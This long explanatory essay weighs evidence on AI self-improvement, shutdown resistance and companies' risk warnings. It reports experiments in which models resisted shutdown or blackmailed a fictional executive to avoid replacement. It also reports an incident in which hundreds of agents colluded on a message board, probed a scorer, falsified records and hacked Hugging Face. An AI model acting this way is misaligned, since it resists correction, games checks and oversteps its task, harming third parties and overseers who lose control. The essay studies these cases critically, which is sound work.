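Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that period, each point brought a compounded gain of about 9%. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

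So the loop seems too weak to sustain itself, and 9% is probably too high, since it relies on the staff's own estimates. But 9% is an average, and the recent gain per point may have been larger. If staff went from twice to four times their original output over the last four points, each of those points raised output by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger.

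The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but another estimate they list is a tenfold yearly increase. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% exceeds. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold rises again. They acknowledge a "high degree of uncertainty", and two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they "can't rule out a substantial acceleration".

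Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that it would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to do so. He takes OpenAI's data to show that AI can automate only short pieces of research, and argues that each improvement in AI brings a smaller speedup than the last. Writing in September 2026, he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

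Naam agrees with Cunningham's team that the loop was too weak to sustain itself, but they disagree about how much stronger it would have to get. By Cunningham's figures, it would have to strengthen by a factor of less than two, which might take only a few more generations of models. By Naam's figures, companies are still far from a self-sustaining loop.

Anthropic's assessment changed within weeks. In September, it reported no sustained twofold acceleration in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model. Later that autumn, Anthropic revised the filing for its share offering to disclose that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional blog post by an OpenAI employee.

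A few days after that, METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, reported that as of October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks "at around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup that began in late 2025, and it guessed that about 80% of the current speedup was due to AI. If progress went from one unit a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit.

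This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI progress, but outsiders can't easily check it. METR relied on an ability score that Anthropic uses internally, and Anthropic blacked out much of the data in the public version. Hyperdimensional reports that some critics thought the study lacked rigour, while others pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

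Even if METR is right, it would take several successive speedups, without matching growth in staff and chips, to show that the loop sustains itself. One doubling of the rate is not enough. A company that used to double its models' ability every 12 months and now does so every six has sped up a lot, but if all its later doublings also take six months, growth is steady again at a faster rate. "Well-specified tasks" are also the kind that agents already do best, and the papers that Kirgis's reviewers rejected were not work of that kind.

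### "Fairy tale" and "starting to happen"

Cal Newport and Dario Amodei are each right about one meaning of "recursive self-improvement". Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, thinks invoking recursive self-improvement lets people skip the technical details. Amodei wrote in September that it was "starting to happen" across the industry.

A note for METR found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help. Recursive self-improvement in the first sense is clearly happening, so it is wrong to call it a fairy tale. AI is not improving itself without human help, since Anthropic's index found no area of research in which Claude works fully autonomously.

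Amodei's phrase "starting to happen" is easy to misread. Three months earlier, his company had defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its successor, and had said, "We are not there yet." A reader who knows that definition will take his phrase to mean more than the measurements support. The measurements do show rapid movement toward recursive self-improvement. In six months, AI went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, if its ratings of its own work are about right.

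These figures don't refute Newport's more careful claim that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, because faster progress on well-specified tasks may never lead to it. El Louadi's claim that self-improvement experiments level off after a cycle or two is harder to apply to a company that keeps adding people, data and computing power between cycles.

Neither the figures nor the sceptics rule out an intelligence explosion in the next few years, and some of the field's best-known researchers want governments to prepare for one. In September 2026, more than 20 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* According to the Israeli news site Srugim, they argue that if AI becomes expert at AI research, a single organisation could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.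 They also expect that within the next few years AI will be able to take over projects that now require months of human work.

Millions of extra researchers wouldn't make research a million times faster, because they would all be waiting for the same computers. But the dangers the paper describes could arise at a much slower pace. New ways to attack computer systems could arrive faster than countries can build defences. If people do less of the research, they would understand less about what the resulting systems can do. One company or country could also gain an enormous lead. The researchers warn that the chance to act may disappear once an explosion begins.

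Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The result doesn't show how likely they thought this was, and 25 people is a small group.

The paper proposes that companies regularly report how much of their research AI does, that independent auditors work inside the companies, and that governments limit how fast the most advanced systems may improve over a set period. Such a limit would be burdensome, and hard to justify unless progress is accelerating. Regular reporting would be much less burdensome, and it would help settle the argument between Naam and Cunningham's team. The team could find no public figures on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI researchers, which is one of the numbers needed to calculate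 how strong the loop is.

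## Do AI systems resist being shut down or stopped?

A limit on how fast AI may improve is useful only if people can stop a system that exceeds it. Researchers tested this in 2025 by telling models they were about to be switched off. The most serious evidence came a year later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but very little of that evidence concerns agents trying to avoid being shut down.

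### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known test and described it in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that requesting another problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

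Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the three most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. He doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption.

The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Even a 2% rate could matter in practice, because if a company told 10,000 such agents to stop, about 200 would carry on.

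A team at Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation. It built a similar test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. Gemini complied in only 7% of 1,000 runs, but in 84% when the team told it in advance to allow a shutdown. In the runs that still failed, the model's written reasoning mentioned the unfinished maths and often included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

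The DeepMind team concluded that the model had two instructions from the same user and that it was unclear which mattered more. When the team stated that the shutdown came first and explained how to comply with it, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in all 500 of theirs. They still complied when the message said that a newer model would replace them and that they would be wiped. Gemini's true failure rate under those instructions is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of 1,000 successes in a row.

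Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions of its own, and some resistance remained. It also found that models were less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording, which worked less well than the team's own. Both sets of results can be right, because the rate of resistance depends heavily on how the instruction is phrased.

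The DeepMind explanation is partly convincing. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most when it was about to be wiped, but the models didn't resist at all in that case. However, Palisade's instructions were clearer than "ambiguous" suggests. A teenager told to finish his homework on the laptop, but to hand it over if his sister needs it, would know to hand it over when she asks.

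The explanation does not remove the original worry about shutdown, because risk researchers' argument has only ever required an unfinished task, not a survival drive. The DeepMind team hopes that developers can address this by stating which instructions take priority. Its critics reply that developers would need such a rule for every harmful shortcut an agent might find, and can only write rules for the shortcuts they think of.

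Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future models probably will too. He denies that this shows they would resist if continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. Nothing was at stake in Palisade's test, which was one study of one task. He adds that the resistance came mostly from Grok 4. That is fair for the runs with an explicit instruction, but without one, all three of the most capable models resisted.

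He also compares an obedient agent to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI system could likewise prefer to finish its work and still stop when told to, but developers would have to train it to do so reliably, and Grok 4 shows that they don't always succeed. Companies have since released several generations of models, so these rates may not describe current ones.

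### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 was the email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. In 96% of runs of the main version of the test, Anthropic reported, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested sixteen models from several companies, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in about 80% of runs. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

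Many people objected that the scenario was contrived, because the inbox contained a threat, a secret and a deadline rather than the thousands of dull messages in a real one. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately left the models few other options, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

A model might also treat an obviously staged scenario as fiction and supply the expected plot. Anthropic checked this by asking Claude to consider whether it was in a test. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that Claude was only treating the scenario as fiction. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

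Anthropic's experiment is contrived, as crash tests are. It shows that a model can resort to blackmail without anyone asking it to, but the 96% rate doesn't measure how often an assistant in a real office would do so, just as a crash test doesn't measure how often drivers hit walls.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield of Britain's AI Security Institute and his colleagues proposed standards for this research. They compared the research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. The researcher Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied his teachers'.

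Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming AI risks repeating these mistakes when it relies on striking anecdotes, lacks a clear hypothesis, or uses words such as "wants" and "pretends" without justifying them. They ask for comparison conditions that could prove the researcher wrong. The DeepMind team ran a good one. They moved the shutdown to after the maths was finished, when it no longer conflicted with the task, and all three models complied every time. Palisade's work also goes beyond anecdote, because it reports rates for many models and several wordings.

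### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, not whether they would resist shutdown. In each exercise an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The instructions told the agent to use one specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that, because of their own mistake, 30% to 40% of the exercises can't be solved that way.

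OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On 8 July an agent whose exercise was impossible started leaving messages for others on a shared internal system. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the system as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

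Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. They didn't rely on this method because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

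Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were looking for more than answers to the test, the motive reported in early coverage, including an article by Fortune (2026). They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most had more than one motive. Ninety-seven sought access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. The researchers had no time to check these classifications closely.

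Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the message board, so it would be wrong to say that its agents generally attack other companies. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Another asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea after a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulative. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

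The agents looked for ways around automated security checks, and in at least 96 transcripts they made small falsifications while testing ways to alter the record. They were mostly trying to fool the scorer, though, and the researchers found only rare and weak signs that the agents were hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some agents noted that it no longer worked and waited or told the other agents.

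Some agents volunteered for experiments that might make them crash or fail their exercise, so that the others could learn more about the scoring, and a number of them did crash. Many of these volunteers were nearly out of time or believed they could no longer pass. A survival drive would produce the opposite behavior, but volunteering makes sense for agents trying to get a passing score for the group.

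The transcripts were too long for the investigation's three researchers to read in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Sol also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and the researchers can't rule out that it misled them. They didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should cover both, according to The Decoder.

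Other incidents came to light over the next two months. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic's agents hacked four companies, Meta's hacked one, and OpenAI's hit a German wiki and RubyGems, a widely used library of software. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, though OpenAI called their actions "benign". The problem therefore involves agents from several companies, but we can't tell how common it is because nobody has published how many agents ran without incident.

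### An unintended goal or negligent security?

Some people blame the agents' goals for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wanted to find out how well its models could hack, but the agents worked towards a passing score by whatever means they could find. Risk researchers have warned for years about this gap between a score and its purpose. OpenAI says the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

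Ajeya Cotra went much further, writing in an essay quoted by The Nation that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a personal impression, and the agents had serious limitations. They never found a general way to fool the scorer, and many of their runs ended at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside their control stopped them. But Cotra had studied the transcripts, and hundreds of agents had organised a large attack without any human directing them.

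Other people blame OpenAI's security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages and reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
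- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared system. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.
- On 7 July, after making repairs, OpenAI resumed the hacking tests.
- On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Even if he is right, OpenAI could still have been negligent.

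These two explanations are compatible, because the attack required both causes. If OpenAI had stopped the run in June and properly sealed off the tests, the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face. If every agent had refused to take part, as at least one did, the weak security would not have harmed Hugging Face.

Nobody intended the attack, but OpenAI did intend some of the traits that made it possible. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. Wijk and colleagues think those safeguards would probably have prevented many of the agents' actions.

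The two explanations suggest different remedies. If security was the whole problem, better containment would solve it. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports researchers' view that better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The events of July partly support this view. OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found and erased the agents' messages, but two days later agents had built a new message board by another route. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems.

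This is weaker evidence against containment than it looks, because OpenAI's repairs left much of the old set-up in place. Properly sealing the test might have worked. But companies can't keep agents sealed off for ever, because customers buy them for tasks that involve using the internet and working with other software.

Present-harms critics have no reason to deny that the agents behaved as reported. They accuse the companies of negligence, and the incident gives them a named company, a victim and a list of missed warnings. Timnit Gebru nevertheless dismissed a request to debunk one account of the attack, writing that she hadn't spent decades doing research "to talk about the Cookie Monster not being real". Her reply is reasonable for people who think the agents are alive, but it doesn't explain what happened to Hugging Face's servers.

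### Behaviour, desire and consciousness

One agent that discovered the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its transcript, and others wrote about helping their peers. Language models learn to write from people, who write like this when they are excited, so these words are much better evidence of what an agent may do next than of whether it feels anything.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) separate what a system observably does from claims about what lies behind it. They argue that an AI system can pursue a goal with some independence without having human-like intentions or moral responsibility. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires. For example, a chess player can better predict a program's moves by assuming that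 it wants to protect its queen, without believing that the program would be upset to lose it.

The warnings about losing control depend only on behaviour of this kind. Richard Seymour compares a language model's inner goals to a thermostat's, but a thermostat turns the heating back on when someone opens a window, whether or not it has an inner life. Likewise, an agent that keeps working around the controls people put on it is just as dangerous without consciousness. Whether AI systems can suffer is a separate question, which matters for how people should treat them.

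It matters whether the behaviour carries over to other tasks. If an agent resists shutdown only because a maths test is unfinished, a clear instruction may be enough to stop it. If training has given it a general tendency to get around obstacles, instructions will work less well. The DeepMind team's results suggest that the unfinished task explains the resistance in the maths test. The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain that way, because agents acknowledged in writing that it was outside their task and carried on.

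As Thorstad argues, the extinction warnings would be right only if a system resisted people even when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, and succeeded. No experiment has shown either, and agents that break rules to pass a test might still stop if they recognised that people would die. Wijk and colleagues' report doesn't settle this, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that it would not cover whether the agents would have been willing to do more serious harm.

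## Are the warnings a commercial strategy?

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, regardless of what anyone at OpenAI privately believes. But outsiders can't inspect most of the systems that companies warn about, so they have to decide how far to trust the people giving the warnings. Both sides cite timing, money and lobbying, and both tend to treat any fact that fits their theory as proof.

A fact supports one theory over another only if it fits the other less well. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof won't last the winter. An honest roofer who had found rot and a crook who wanted the work would both say this, so she learns almost nothing from the warning about which he is. If he adds that her neighbour could patch it for £50, she learns a lot more, because a crook would hardly ever say that.

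### A worked example

Imagine the head of an AI company who warns of extinction. The three facts about her below are invented, and so are the numbers.

| Fact | Chance of it if she is sincere | Chance of it if she isn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives the warning a month before selling shares | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| She wrote about the same fear in a private diary years before she had a company | 50% | 10% | 5 |
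| Her company drops a costly safety promise | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

Someone with no opinion about her starts with even odds that she is sincere. Multiplying by the three ratios gives odds of about 1.9 to one, or a 65% chance. Someone more suspicious, who starts at 20%, ends up at about 32%. Both now trust her more, even though two of the three facts count against her, because the diary outweighs the other two.

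Nobody knows the real percentages, and people will disagree about them. The multiplication also gives the wrong answer if someone counts the same fact more than once, for example by treating ten columnists who point out that she is about to sell shares as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Who profits from fear

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list ways that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies: it makes their products look powerful, helps them influence regulation, attracts recruits and encourages investment. A lot of money is involved. When Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, Dario Amodei and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

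That is a strong reason to check what they say, but the timing of the warnings adds little to it. AI companies raise money so often that a warning in almost any month would come close to a fundraising effort.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks the warnings do too much damage to be marketing. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he wrote. He concedes that warning that a product might kill everyone can make it sound too powerful not to buy. But after Anthropic's researchers spoke out in September, politicians called for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed to grow fast to justify their valuations. He thought this could hurt both companies' share offerings.

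It is hard to tell whether he was right about the offerings, because nobody knows what Anthropic's shares would have sold for without the warnings. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had planned. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion people had been discussing in early October, but the shares opened a third higher on the first day of trading.

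Marketing can fail, so a warning that hurt sales may still have been meant to help them. Kantrowitz's argument is stronger if the speaker could foresee the damage, or saw it and kept issuing warnings.

The Nation makes a similar argument about public opinion, which has turned against AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. But the yearly figures in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) show that nearly all of the rise came between 2022 (38%) and 2023 (52%), and that the share has hardly changed since.

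The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out during that gap. But many people also first got to know ChatGPT then, since OpenAI had released it less than two weeks before the 2022 survey, and the poll can't show whether the warnings or ChatGPT worried them. The poll also has no question about extinction. Many of those polled may have been thinking about work, since 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew did its 2026 survey in June, before the latest warnings.

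Talk of extinction has not won over the public, and anyone who hoped it would has had three years to notice. Perhaps it was aimed at investors, who may be attracted to a product that frightens other people.

If fear sold AI, though, the other people who sell it would presumably use it too, and most of them have played down the danger. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, said "more hysterical". According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

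So technology companies don't usually use fear to sell their products. This is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because a young company with no chips or phones to sell may need a more dramatic story than Nvidia does.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's warnings could be taken as sincere because they take up so much of its prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential buyers of its shares. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

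But American law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, who may sue if a company leaves one out. A company's lawyers would write that its models could "resist shutdown", as Anthropic's did, whether or not its leaders believed it. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common.

The tone is more informative than the length. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down to sound as much as possible like a normal business. He also thinks the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement. If talk of extinction attracted investors, a document written for them would probably contain more of it. Anthropic seems to have thought that investors wanted the powerful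 technology and would rather not dwell on the danger.

Public warnings also carry a legal risk. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. An executive who has said for years that his product could be catastrophic will find it hard to deny knowing about the risk.

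### What the companies ask of governments

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. He then spent a month touring world capitals to call for regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports what OpenAI had asked for in private, based on freedom-of-information requests.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper about the draft AI Act. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. It opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and hiring, such as drafting job descriptions. The version the European Parliament approved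 in June 2023 left the amendment out. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

A company might lobby like this whether or not it believed its own warnings. GPT-3 posed no risk of escaping human control, and someone terrified of superintelligence can still think that a tool for writing job descriptions needs only light rules. The paper is therefore poor evidence that Altman was faking his fear. It is much better evidence for another claim by the present-harms critics, that OpenAI welcomes rules for future machines but resists them for the products it already sells.

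Since then, people in the industry have put far more money into elections. Fortune (2025) reported that a new super PAC, Leading the Future, had $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. A rival group, Public First Action, supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

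The two groups fought over the congressional candidacy of Alex Bores, who was behind New York's AI safety law. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that committees favouring regulation spent $19 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who told both companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them, then promised to pursue the same kind of regulation as Bores.

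Timnit Gebru argues that the companies talk up superintelligence to escape regulation. Brockman's donations fit that theory well, but Anthropic's don't, because its $40 million was meant to support candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic's donations do fit David Sacks's theory that the company wants rules that will hurt its competitors, but they would also make sense if the company's fear is sincere.

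Choosing between those last two explanations requires looking at the rules themselves. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a Californian law that puts its heaviest duties on AI developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A company trying to use regulation against start-ups would be very unlikely to choose that threshold, unless it expected later laws to lower it.

### Promises and pauses

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and it no longer commits to pausing unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

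A company that had never meant its pledge to pause would be expected to drop it, but a company that honestly feared being overtaken by a less careful rival might have dropped it too. The change should still make people trust Anthropic's promises less, because a pledge to pause is most useful when competitors are close, and that is when the new policy lets the company keep going.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and paused more in September. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI a lot of money, since an unreleased model brings in no revenue.

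But it did these things after its agents had attacked real companies, which would have given even an executive who had never thought about extinction good reason to hold back. The pauses show that OpenAI took a danger in its own products seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of what its leaders expect from superintelligence.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, which people will be able to check. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal reports that the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, so he won't be able to blame outside shareholders if he breaks the promise. He will be under pressure, because Anthropic has committed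 to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and $70 billion of that is due within a year.

### Executives, employees and academics

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Altman was saying similar things in private. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded that it almost certainly wasn't. In that case, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

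Altman had no chatbot to advertise, but he wanted something from Musk, who was very rich, was already publicly afraid of AI, and went on to fund OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit accuses Altman of preying on that fear. An insincere Altman could have written much the same email, so it is weaker evidence than the diary in the worked example. Other emails show that the founders thought about appearances. In 2016 OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever told Musk that openness was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, but that the company could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI.

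For a while Altman sounded calmer as his company grew. In late 2023, a few months after signing the extinction statement, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. If he was using fear to sell ChatGPT, it would be odd to stop while the company was growing. He may have needed the fear to raise his first money and later found optimism more profitable, but if his warnings and his silence both count as salesmanship, nothing he said could have counted against the theory.

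Employees have less say over strategy than company leaders and can lose a lot by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down once the terms became public, but he couldn't have counted on that. Evan Hubinger gave his 10% estimate weeks before his employer filed to sell shares. Advertising seems an unlikely motive for either man.

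Kantrowitz points out that people who speak out can benefit through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. He doesn't think this makes the warnings wrong, but it does mean that resigning isn't purely a sacrifice. Still, few people would give up most of their savings for a chance at these benefits.

Employees don't always agree with their bosses, either. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but dropped the idea after massive pushback from OpenAI's staff. So it can be misleading to ask what "OpenAI" believes, because some of its employees may be frightened while its president pays for campaigns against regulation.

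Many of the academics who give these warnings have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio runs a non-profit. Alarm can still bring them attention and donations. Bristow and colleagues also warn that well-meaning academics who talk about existential risk can end up promoting AI companies.

Hinton's sincerity doesn't show that Altman is sincere, but it does make it very unlikely that marketing departments invented the fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread that fear, in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

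### When a sincere belief pays

Someone can believe a warning and profit from it. A founder might think that AI could kill everyone, that somebody will build it anyway, and that her company is more careful than its rivals. She would then see raising billions of dollars, hiring the best researchers and selling more of her product as safety measures. Anthropic presents its share offering this way, as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News.

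An Anthropic founder doesn't have to lie to anyone, but she is badly placed to find a mistake in her own reasoning. Finding one might cost her $20 billion, which is about the average value of a founder's stake at the offer price.

A founder like this would warn the public and support rules that bind all companies, but she wouldn't stop work on her own and would eventually drop a promise that bound only her company. Anthropic's record is close to this. It spent $40 million on candidates who want stricter rules, which a complete cynic would have had less reason to do. It also dropped its pledge to pause, which a company that put safety above everything else would probably have kept. OpenAI's motives are harder to judge because its president has funded opponents of stricter rules.

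Even if every executive who warned of danger were doing so cynically, the danger could still be real. In 2020 the investment firm Hindenburg Research accused the truck maker Nikola of fraud after betting that Nikola's shares would fall, so it stood to make money if people believed it. Among other things, it said that Nikola had filmed a truck that couldn't drive by rolling it down a hill. The claim about the hill was true, and a jury later convicted Nikola's founder of fraud. Hindenburg's motive was a good reason to check its claims carefully, but not to dismiss them.

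If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not there was any danger, a listener should neither raise nor lower her estimate of the risk because of his warning. She can look instead for evidence that doesn't depend on his honesty. For example, Hugging Face found the intruders in its own systems and went to the police before OpenAI said anything.

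## Do warnings about future AI take attention from present harms?

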